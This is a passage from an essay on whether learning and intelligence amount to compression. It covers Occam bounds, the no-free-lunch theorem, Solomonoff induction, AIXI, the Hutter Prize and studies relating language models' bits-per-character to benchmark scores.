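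These guarantees are narrow. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that they hold for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original. Requential coding likewise describes the student, which imitates its teacher. Finzi and colleagues add that their bound covers only predicting single tokens in the contexts of the training data, and that it doesn't explain why the models are so compressible. No bound of this type covers performance on a new kind of task.

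### Short rules or few rules?

The claim that learning is compression goes further than the claim that compression guarantees generalisation. Part of it is easy to show, because anything that predicts better than chance also compresses. For example, a system that has learned to label new emails with 5% errors can be used to encode 10,000 new labels in about 2,900 bits. However, the system's own description may still be long, as the weights of the network for handwritten digits were.

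A deeper objection is that the proof of the Occam theorem relies only on how few short rules there are, not on shortness itself. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this by listing all rules in order and keeping only those whose serial number is p^(p^p) for some prime p up to the number of examples. For 10,000 examples this leaves 1,229 rules, nearly all of them too long for any computer to store. If one of them fit every example, its error would be at most about 0.12%, a much better guarantee than the one for the 1,000-bit rule. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, conclude that the 1987 paper is not really about Occam's razor.

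A good answer to this is that anyone who has settled on 1,229 rules in advance can number them, and each number takes only 11 bits, so even the monstrous rules are short in that code. Aaronson (2011) makes the general point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a small set of rules is the same thing as a set of rules with succinct descriptions. This keeps the link between learning and compression but weakens it, because "short" now means short in a code chosen beforehand, and such a code need not favour anything people would call simple.

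The choice of language matters less with more data. If an interpreter between two languages takes 10,000 bits, switching languages can add 69 percentage points to the Occam limit for 10,000 examples, but less than 0.1 points for ten million. The theorem is worthless if the language is chosen after seeing the data, because for any rule one can invent a language in which it is one bit long.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, therefore defends a preference for simple classes of rules, but not for simple individual rules. The VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on how one writes down its members. Modern versions of MDL similarly use codes designed for a whole class of models, so the result depends less on how one describes any single model. Even so, the guarantee is only that the result will be close to the best rule in the class, and that rule may be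 poor.

Daniel Herrmann pressed the objection further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex rules. Herrmann argued that it learns just as well from the same number of examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that an infinite class may have no most complex rule. More importantly, a small set of rules is useful only if it contains one that fits. A learner that starts with the shortest rules and gradually raises the limit will eventually reach the correct rule without knowing anything else about the problem, whereas an arbitrary small set will probably miss it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider this a practical advantage of short rules, but agree with Herrmann that it does not make a short rule more likely to be true.

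### The no-free-lunch dispute

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally badly on average over every way the world could be. Among all the possible labellings of emails that match the labels a learner has already seen, the next new email is spam in exactly half. If every labelling is equally likely, the examples carry no information about new cases, and a preference for short rules is no better than a preference for long ones.

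The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict the Occam theorem, which applies only when a short rule fits. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 emails, and rules of 1,000 bits can produce at most 2^1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10²⁷⁰⁰. So in nearly all the possible worlds that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over, the learner would find no short rule and would have no guarantee.

Defenders of compression reply that real data are very different from a random choice among all possible labellings. Files can be compressed, and physical laws fit on a page. Solomonoff induction assumes this regularity by giving shorter programs more weight from the start. Keinath-Esmail and Louis add that neural networks have a similar bias towards simple functions. The reply convincingly explains why compression works in our world, but it makes that success depend on a fact about the world. A learner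 in a different world would need a different bias, and a learner that already has information about its problem can often do better than one that relies on a general preference for brevity.

### Is the weakest hypothesis better than the shortest?

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the preference for brevity altogether, arguing that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best generalisation. Bennett instead favours weakness, a measure of how many possibilities a hypothesis leaves open. Two hypotheses may both give the right answers in every case so far, although one rules out much less about other cases. The one that rules out less would still be correct on more of the larger tasks that include the known cases, whatever its length.

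Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, any other criterion that beats weakness on some tasks does worse on others. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

The result is compatible with the Occam theorem, which guarantees that a short enough rule will do well but not that the shortest rule will do best. It is harder to reconcile with the view that learning is compression. A defender of that view can answer that the experiments, like the no-free-lunch theorem, unrealistically assume that tasks are equally likely. The shortest hypothesis in one language also may not be the shortest in another, so the defender can add that the experiments test a particular language as well as the principle of choosing the shortest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is also a small domain from which to draw a general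 conclusion.

In a later paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett tries to explain why short hypotheses usually do generalise in practice. Systems with limited space, such as organisms shaped by natural selection, benefit from giving their most versatile hypotheses the simplest forms. Brevity and generalisation then occur together, but brevity is not the cause. A defender of MDL can accept much of this, because a good code in MDL gives short codewords to the hypotheses most likely to be useful. Bennett and the defender of MDL still disagree about whether a learner should look for short descriptions or whether they are a by-product of learning by other means.

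## Can intelligence be defined through compression?

The Occam theorem assumes that the examples are independent, but successive words in a text or days in a life are not. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that doesn't need this assumption. Hutter later added a planner to it, and the result is the most developed attempt to define intelligence mathematically.

### Solomonoff induction

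The three inventors of Kolmogorov complexity had different purposes. According to Bédard, Kolmogorov was interested in information, Chaitin in randomness and Solomonoff in induction, meaning how to predict the future from the past. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The total weight behind some data x is

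M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb)/M(x).

Suppose the data are ABABAB and only two programs fit. One takes 10 bits and prints AB forever. The other takes 15 bits and prints AB three times, then only Bs. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is A is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is B instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data.

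These weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees this as long as no program is the beginning of another. Bédard proves it by assigning each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. A program of ℓ bits gets an interval of width 2^(−ℓ), and the intervals don't overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1.

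The predictor's total error has a limit, and for data without any randomness the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a program of L bits generates the data. It is one of the programs in the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−L), however long x becomes.
2. The probabilities that the predictor gives to the actual symbols, multiplied together, are at least M(x). Arithmetic coding with these probabilities therefore needs at most L bits for the whole sequence, apart from its small overhead.
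3. A symbol with a probability below 1/2 takes more than one bit. This can happen fewer than L times.

If a 1,000-bit program can print the binary digits of π, the predictor will give the correct next digit a probability below 1/2 on fewer than 1,000 occasions, no matter how many digits it predicts.

For a source that involves chance, the limit applies to the extra bits the predictor needs compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. The expected total is at most K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of the source μ, plus a constant. When the symbols are binary, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is also at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the predicted probability will be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times on average, however long the sequence is.

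The same argument covers rival predictors. On any data, a computable predictor can save at most about as many bits over Solomonoff's mixture as the length of its own program, which for a language model includes the weights. In this ideal case, therefore, prediction and compression coincide.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor watches but never acts. In 2000 Hutter combined it with a planner to make AIXI, an ideal agent in an unknown environment. At each step AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats the environment as a program q that receives the agent's actions as input. It discards every program that contradicts its experience so far, and picks the plan π with the highest value of

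Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(q, π), summed over the remaining programs q.

V(q, π) is the total reward that an agent following the plan π would receive from q up to some fixed time. A plan can prescribe different actions for different observations, much as a chess player prepares replies to several moves. AIXI carries out the first action, observes the result and then repeats the calculation.

Compression enters this formula only through Solomonoff's weights, 2^(−ℓ(q)). The planner maximises expected reward and does no compression itself. For example, suppose two programs remain, of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so it has a probability of 80%. Pressing the left button would earn a reward of 0.5 if the shorter program is true and nothing if the longer one is. Pressing the right button would earn 0.3 if the shorter program is true and 1 if the longer one is. The expected reward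 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for left and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though left would earn more if the shorter program is true.

Popular accounts sometimes omit this. Baldrson's 2006 announcement on the news site Slashdot, *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*, described Hutter's theory as finding the smallest program that predicts the observations and then assuming that this program controls the environment, but an agent built that way would press left.

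One could also reverse AIXI's planner, so that the agent picks the plan with the lowest value. This agent would have the same predictor as AIXI, and so would compress equally well, but it would earn as little reward as it could. Within Hutter's theory, therefore, intelligence and compression cannot be the same thing.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence uses almost the same formula to score an agent:

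Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and V(μ, π) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by construction if both formulas use the same universal computer.

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests do with number series and the C-test does with letter puzzles graded by complexity. However, the weights describe the environments, not the agent. The formula doesn't measure how well the agent compresses, how long its program is or whether it learns, so Blockhead, the giant look-up table, could score very well.

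There is a good argument that ordinary agents still need something like compression. An agent that always presses the left button gets the maximum reward in a world that rewards pressing left, but none in the mirror world that rewards pressing right, and the two worlds have nearly the same complexity. To do well in both, it has to use its observations to find out which world it is in. An agent with limited memory has to exploit regularities to do this across billions of possible worlds. This supports a form of the claim that compression is necessary for intelligence, but as a consequence of the definition and the added assumption that memory is limited.

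### Text compression instead of the Turing test

Mahoney's proposal puts compression into the score itself. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing this test. An ideal compressor knows the probability P of every string that could occur in human conversation. After a question Q, it could calculate

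P(A | Q) = P(QA) / P(Q)

for every possible answer A, and choose an answer at random with these probabilities. Its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, so the judge would have nothing to go on.

The implication is weaker in the other direction, because a machine can give one convincing answer at a time without having accurate probabilities for the answers it didn't give. So compression is, if anything, the harder task. It is also easier to score, because it needs no judges, anyone can repeat the measurement, and the result is a number instead of a pass or fail.

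The argument extends to other language tasks. Mahoney's example is that "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound alike. To choose between them, a speech recogniser needs an estimate of which is more probable in English, and a text compressor needs the same estimate to save bits. In 2006 no machine could pass the Turing test. Systems trained largely to predict text now converse fluently, which supports Mahoney's argument, although they also go through post-training.

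However, the argument concerns ideal compression, and no real compressor is ideal. Two programs that compress text to 5% above the limit may have different weaknesses. If one is weak in spelling and the other in following an argument, a judge would notice the second weakness much sooner. Even the ideal compressor would give people's typical answers, including their typical mistakes. It would pass a test of resemblance to people, which is only one idea of intelligence.

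### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, with a nominal fund of 50,000 euros. In 2020 the extract grew to one gigabyte, a file called enwik9, and the fund to 500,000 euros. Hutter's premise is that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures", in the words of the prize's question-and-answer page. He chose Wikipedia because it covers enough of human knowledge to make the test broad.

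The rules of the Hutter Prize are strict:

- Entrants normally submit a compressor and the self-extracting archive it produces. The score is the size of both together.
- If the old record is L bytes and the new one S, the winner receives 500,000 × (L − S)/L euros. An improvement of less than 1% earns nothing.
- Each program must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. On one core of the official test laptop this is about 49 hours.
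- Programs may use 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most neural networks run.
- Winners must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before any award.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. It scored 110,793,128 bytes, an improvement of 1.59% that earned 7,950 euros. The Hutter Prize still listed it as the record in April 2026, and the next winner must score below 109,685,197 bytes. Mahoney's benchmark gives fx2-cmix a slightly smaller total because the prize adds 441,463 bytes for the compressor (Bowery, 2024, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*). At least two later programs, cmix-lex and the submission *cmix-obias*, build on fx2-cmix.

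Progress has been slow. Between 2006 and 2017 Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards for the smaller file, cutting its compressed size by about 17% from the starting record. Rudi Cilibrasi, who co-invented clustering by compression, entered in 2006 but achieved only a 0.9% reduction. The record for enwik9 fell by 5% between 2019 and 2024. The awards total 37,895 euros.

These gains may not make the programs more intelligent. Programmers are allowed to tune a compressor to enwik9, even if it then fails on every other file. The changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include a new order for the Wikipedia articles, which can help because a compressor predicts an article better after processing similar ones. Some of the intelligence behind a record also comes from the programmers, whose months of trial and error don't add to the compressor's size, although any knowledge they put into it does.

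### Why large language models cannot win

A language model with more than about 110 million bytes of weights cannot beat the current record for enwik9, even if it predicts every character perfectly and the compressed text takes no space, because the weights alone are larger than the record. At two bytes per parameter, the limit is about 55 million parameters. Chinchilla, with 140 gigabytes of weights, is more than a thousand times too large. A model with seven billion parameters would take up 14 gigabytes at the same precision, which is also more than the permitted memory.

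An online code avoids sending trained weights but is constrained by the limits on computation. Tufazip's total of 105,388,353 bytes would easily break the record, but it needs two GPUs and about a week. Mahoney's benchmark, which sets no such limits, ranked two other programs above fx2-cmix in March 2026: nncp, a neural network compressor, at 107.3 million bytes, and cmix, at 108.2 million. Cmix needs 31 gigabytes of memory and about a week. He reports that tufazip was second in this ranking in September, but by November, according to Downing, a dozen hybrid compressors, none of which relied on a neural network alone, had better scores.

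*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the size rule has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than another but saves 0.01 bits per byte of text makes up for its size only after compressing about 800 terabytes. The essay says that GPT-5 would rank as "stupider than a cat" by the prize's standard, and that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from supplying researchers with convenient test files.

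Defenders can rightly reply that the theory is sound and the file is just too small, but this means that a total on one gigabyte doesn't rank real systems by intelligence. The prize measures how little information is needed to reproduce a particular file on modest hardware. This is a reasonable measure of economy and is somewhat related to efficiency at acquiring new skills. But the prize was meant to encourage programs that understand human knowledge, and its rules exclude the programs that currently come closest. He, who built tufazip with the compression view in mind, calls compression of one file "a limited measure of intelligence".

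The essay proposes a successor contest that would freeze each entry and then test it on later changes to Wikipedia, with a fixed allowance of computation. A frozen entry could not have memorised text written afterwards, so the size of the model would no longer have to count. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. This would admit large models but change what the contest measures, because a model trained on more news could win without being any better at learning.

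### When the ideal agent behaves badly

Solomonoff's weights depend on which universal computer runs the programs. This does limited harm to prediction, because switching computers adds at most a constant to the total code length, by the invariance theorem. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

Their construction biases the computer towards some habit, such as always pressing the left button. On this computer, short programs describe worlds that behave normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but never give any reward again once the agent does anything else. The computer is still universal because it can run every other program, but those programs need a long prefix and therefore get little weight.

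Suppose the rigged worlds have 99.9% of the weight. In reality the left button gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the right button would give 1. AIXI expects a reward of only about 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 from the right button, so it presses left. It never discovers the mistake, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and the rigged worlds look identical to the real one as long as it presses left. A predictor with a similarly skewed prior would soon recover, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

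The result also undermines universal intelligence as an objective measure. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI agent built for one computer can score close to the minimum, and that any computable agent can score close to the maximum if the computer is chosen to suit it. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

One reply is that the rigged computers are contrived and we should use a natural one. This is sensible in practice, but nobody has found a generally accepted definition of "natural" that excludes all the bad cases. Another reply is to make the agent explore. In 2016 Leike and colleagues showed that an agent can approach the best possible performance in the long run if it repeatedly picks an environment at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But if the world contains traps, an exploring agent may enter one, and the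 guarantee then covers only the best it can do from inside the trap.

Both replies rightly leave the predictor unchanged, because poor compression does not cause AIXI's failure here. The agent that always presses left compresses its own experience to within a constant of the optimum, but it acts stupidly because that experience is too narrow. This is a strong objection to the view that good enough compression is sufficient for intelligence, at least if the agent's own choices produce the data.

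### Uncomputability and computing time

No program can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly, for much the same reason that none can compute K. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations to M(x) from below, but there is no way to tell how far below they are. As a result, nobody can build AIXI or calculate a system's exact universal intelligence.

An uncomputable ideal can still guide approximations. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes an agent that replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression method, and its exact planner with one that samples possible futures. The agent learned several simple games from experience, including a simplified Pac-Man. It did not need record-breaking compression to learn these games, since a file compressor based on context tree weighting ranked only 96th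 in Mahoney's March 2026 list.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) make the search for short programs manageable in another way. They consider only programs that follow a fixed template, and adjust the numbers in the template step by step to shorten the total description. Other researchers use approximations to Kolmogorov complexity to design tests such as SuperARC, which uses no natural language.

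A more practical objection is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, which matters to anyone with a deadline. Solomonoff induction gives a 1,000-bit program that would run for the age of the universe 1,024 times the weight of a 1,010-bit program that produces the same output in a second. Universal intelligence ignores how long an environment takes to compute. It also ignores how long the agent thinks, because the environment waits for each action.

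Leonid Levin's remedy was to add the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂(t), over all programs p that output x in t steps.

Each doubling of the running time then adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. In the example, the slow program is 10 bits shorter than the fast one, but its running time adds about 59 bits more, so the fast program has the lower total. Unlike K, Kt is computable, though computing it usually takes an enormous amount of time. Hutter also described a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. It is computable, but each step takes time proportional to t · 2^l, which is infeasible for programs of even a few hundred bits.

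The *Generic Compression Benchmark* tests compressors on a million strings produced by random programs with limited running time, so tuning a compressor to Wikipedia gives no advantage. The strings are a rough, computable counterpart of Solomonoff's mixture. Choosing a different machine to run the programs, or a different time limit for them, could change which compressor comes first.

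## Do language models that compress better also score better on tests?

Nobody can compute a system's universal intelligence, but a language model's code length and test scores are easy to measure. Since 2024, several groups have compared the two across dozens of models. They agree that models that compress better usually score better, but they disagree about the shape of the relation. It is less clear how much the relation has to do with intelligence.

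### The first broad test

Earlier comparisons had mostly used versions of a single model or models from one family. Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models with different designs, tokenisers and training data. They measured each model's BPC on text from three areas. The text was only weeks or months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. Every model had the same context of 1,900 tokens, because a longer context improves compression but does not help with short test questions.

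| Area | Text compressed | Tests | Correlation of BPC with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl | 5 | −0.935 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code from GitHub, mainly Python | 3 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv | 4 | −0.953 |

With all three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a falling straight line and 0 would mean no linear relation. Predictions of a model's average score from a straight line were typically off by 3.1 percentage points. That is close to the noise in the tests, since rewording the questions can shift a score by two points.

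The line is steep. In mathematics, a reduction of 0.01 BPC, or about 2% of the bits, goes with a score roughly 2.5 points higher. Defenders of the compression claim answer the worry about spelling and arithmetic by saying that, among good models, a small difference in code length can go with a large difference in ability, and this result supports that answer.

The result has several limits. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, because post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text well. They also included only models trained well enough to have the abilities being tested. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) adds that the study measured models without tools, whereas many systems now use tools and feedback to do things that the model alone cannot.

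They also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. To check for leaked test questions, they looked at the 20% of tokens in each question that a model found least likely. If the model gives even those tokens fairly high probabilities, it has probably seen the question before. The Qwen models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the training questions of two mathematics tests and to the test questions of one. All three also scored above the fitted line. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it makes the correlation look stronger. With the Qwen models included, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.89 instead of −0.95.

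The most important limit is that the correlation depends on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with BPC on web pages, or knowledge scores with BPC on code. Even a slight mismatch weakened it somewhat. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, correlated at −0.89 with BPC on web pages and −0.93 with BPC on textbooks. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, BPC on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than BPC on either kind of text alone.

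A model's BPC on one kind of text seems to reflect mostly its command of that kind of text. This makes BPC a useful measure of specific abilities, but it fits poorly with the view that compression ability is intelligence in general, because someone has to know what the tests are about before choosing the text.

### A straight line or a curve?

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear relation between compression and test scores. They suspected that the tests measured ability poorly. A base model may be able to solve a problem but give its answer in a form the scoring program cannot read, or write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of code. Other models have seen instruction-style exercises in training, which inflates their scores.

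To compare the models fairly, Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained each one on 4,995 examples formatted like the tests, taken from sources the models had probably already seen. They stopped the training once the program could read 99% of the answers. On one Python test, this cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to one. They also extended the tests from Python completion to other programming languages and to explaining, repairing and reasoning about code. The relation then reappeared as a curve, with a correlation of −0.956 between BPC and the logarithm of the average score.

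If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, each equal reduction in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose that the score doubles whenever BPC falls by 0.1:

| BPC | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

A straight line from the first point to the last would predict a score of 45 at a BPC of 0.35, which is 17 points above the curve's 28. But if all the models had a BPC between 0.25 and 0.3, a straight line across that range would be off by at most about 0.7 points, far less than the noise in the tests. Xuyang and colleagues think this is why the earlier study found a straight line. They report an error of 0.115 for a straight line through their own data and 0.057 for the curve, but the second figure appears to be in logarithms of the score, so the two are not strictly comparable.

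Their curve cannot continue indefinitely either, since the next step in the example would bring the score to 160 out of 100. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits MMLU scores to an S-shaped curve of the loss, which is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, flat again near the maximum, and almost straight in between. The straight line that Huang and colleagues found is probably the middle of such a curve. They excluded models that had not yet acquired the relevant abilities, which would be at the bottom of the S. The flat top would help explain why they found a weaker correlation (−0.88) on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which the models already averaged over 80%.

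The curve fit average scores clearly better than scores on single tasks. The fit was especially weak for code repair, and it was poor for the database language SQL. One test covering many programming languages showed no relation between compression and scores, partly because some models filled their answers with repetitions and meaningless characters.

### Newer models

The largest replication so far, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and code newly published in July 2026. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had an average code length of 6.0% of the text's original size.

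The models' ranking by compression of technical text closely matched their ranking by MMLU score, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.78). Using all the text instead made little difference (−0.87). A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so the relation need not be linear. Tan and colleagues had the models choose among the options A to D, a format that Huang and colleagues had avoided because some models are specially trained for it, but the relation evidently holds in this format too. However, MMLU is a single and fairly old test, and the largest model has 36 billion parameters, so the strongest systems of 2026 are not included.

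*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also bears on the replication, though less directly. It compares ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Across all these methods and several model sizes, average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against bits per byte on unseen text. The paper reports the same for harder tests, but there it replaces accuracy with the number of bits a model needs to encode the correct answer, since small models get almost nothing right. Both axes then measure compression, which makes the agreement less surprising.

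Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, study a different kind of compression. They measure how close a model's internal representations come to keeping only the information that helps predict the text that follows. This measure also predicts test scores across model families. Because it concerns lossy compression inside the model, the finding supports a related claim but does not replicate the result about code length.

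### Size and training data

The obvious candidate for a common cause of good compression and good scores is scale. Tan and colleagues fitted the compressed size, as a percentage of the original, to a formula that contains only the number of parameters P in billions:

compressed size = 3.2 · P^(−0.29) + 5.3.

According to this formula, a model with one billion parameters compresses the text to 8.5% of its original size and one with ten billion to about 7.0%. Size alone accounts for 91.5% of the differences in compression among the 80 models. Size is also related to test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 across 29 models between the logarithm of the number of parameters and the main ability behind the scores. Larger models could therefore be better at both compression and tests even if neither ability depends on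 the other.

Model size cannot fully explain the correlation between BPC and test scores. Among the ten models with six or seven billion parameters that took the coding tests in Huang and colleagues' published results, the correlation is still about −0.96. Among the six largest general-purpose models, however, the correlation between BPC and knowledge scores is only about −0.3. This is only weak evidence against the relation, because the six scores are all within 2.2 points of each other, but it shows that BPC is a poor guide to choosing among models that are already similar.

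Among the ten smaller models, the three that compress Python code best are the three that their makers trained specially on code, and they also have the three highest scores. This suggests that training data, too, can affect both compression and scores. In Tan and colleagues' results, two models of about 32 billion parameters compress non-English encyclopaedia articles to 6.1% and 9.2% of their original size, probably because they were trained on different amounts of non-English text.

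In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of data by changing one part of the training at a time. They measured the loss on ordinary text and on the correct answers to test questions at more than 6,000 saved stages of training. For each set of training data, the relationship between the two losses followed a smooth curve. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser hardly moved this curve, and neither did replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with a very different one called Mamba. Changing the training data moved it substantially. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text equally well but differ on test questions because they were trained on different data.

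A defender of the compression claim can answer that size and data may improve a model's abilities by helping it learn to compress. This is a fair reply, and correlations across existing models cannot refute it. But it implies that models with the same data and the same code length should have the same abilities, which researchers can test.

### Equal code length, unequal ability

In Huang and colleagues' coding results, it is easy to find pairs of models that seem to break this rule. Deepseek-llm-67b and Llama-2-70b have almost the same BPC on Python code, 0.280 and 0.287, but their average scores are 43.0 and 30.4. Deepseek-coder-6.7b compresses worse than Jamba-52b (0.262 against 0.244) but scores 11 points higher. These models had different training data, though, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the Deepseek-coder models were trained on material resembling the tests, but could not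 confirm it.

A controlled experiment in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. The experiment compared a standard model, with 24 layers and about one billion parameters, to a "looped" model that runs through 12 layers twice. The looped model does as much computation as the standard one with about half the parameters. A third model had 24 separate layers, but its training rewarded similarity between successive blocks of layers. All three learned from the same text.

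| Model | Perplexity | Recall of facts (%) | Mathematics word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 |
| Looped, 12 layers used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 |
| 24 layers, similar blocks | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 |

Perplexity expresses the loss as 2 to the power of the number of bits per token, so lower is better. The looped model needs about 3% more bits than the standard one but scores five points higher on the mathematics problems. The third model differs from the standard one by only 0.004 bits per token and scores seven points higher.

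Saunshi and colleagues plotted scores against loss during training for looped and ordinary models. At the same loss, the two kinds of model scored about the same on questions that depend on memory, but the looped models scored higher on problems that require reasoning. Code length may track knowledge more closely than reasoning because remembered names, dates and set phrases save bits throughout a text, while few of its words depend on reasoning.

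These models are small by current standards, and six sets of word problems are a narrow test of reasoning. But other papers report similar findings. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) reports that models grown during training by copying some of their layers reason better than other models with the same loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares groups of models that are identical except for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in some groups the model with the lower loss did worse.

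This conflicts with what Mayilvahanan and colleagues inferred from their curves, that models with the same data and a similar loss will perform much alike on tests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to judge model designs by their loss alone. Both the finding and the inference could be roughly right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied designs in common use, and the correspondence may hold for those but not for looped models, in which case it isn't a general law about compression.

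A defender of the compression view could also count the bits needed to describe the model, which BPC leaves out. The looped model has only half as many parameters to describe. In the third model, corresponding weights in successive blocks were almost parallel (a cosine similarity of about 0.98), so a good code could probably describe them in fewer bits too. If the total code length included the model, the better reasoners might turn out to be the better compressors. This idea is promising, and measuring total code lengths would test it. But it gives up BPC as the measure of intelligence, and the correlations are with BPC.

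### Is the average score a measure of intelligence?

Even if BPC predicts average test scores, that average may be a poor measure of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single number can measure intelligence well. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments. But there are countless kinds of goals and environments, and no principled way to list and weight them. For any formula that combines them into one score, another about equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

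Which of two models has the higher average score can depend on how the tests are weighted, and nothing about intelligence determines the right weights. In Huang and colleagues' study, Mixtral-8x7b scored higher than Deepseek-llm-67b in mathematics (48.9 against 44.2), lower in coding (39.1 against 43.0) and about the same in general knowledge. If all 12 tests count equally, Mixtral is ahead by 52.4 to 51.6. If coding counts for half the total and the other two areas for a quarter each, Deepseek is ahead by 48.2 to 47.6.

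Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the choice of weights matters less. Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the pattern of scores across many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. A single factor explains 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which looks at the most advanced models, and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although that paper keeps two further factors.

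These results weaken the objection considerably for today's language models, since most reasonable averages will rank the models in a similar order. They do not answer it in general, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main examples are animals and machines with very uneven abilities, while the models in these studies have similar designs and training. The tests are also alike, and in the neuropsychological study the single factor is taken partly as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. The common factor can weaken when tests differ more. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test are almost uncorrelated (0.04).

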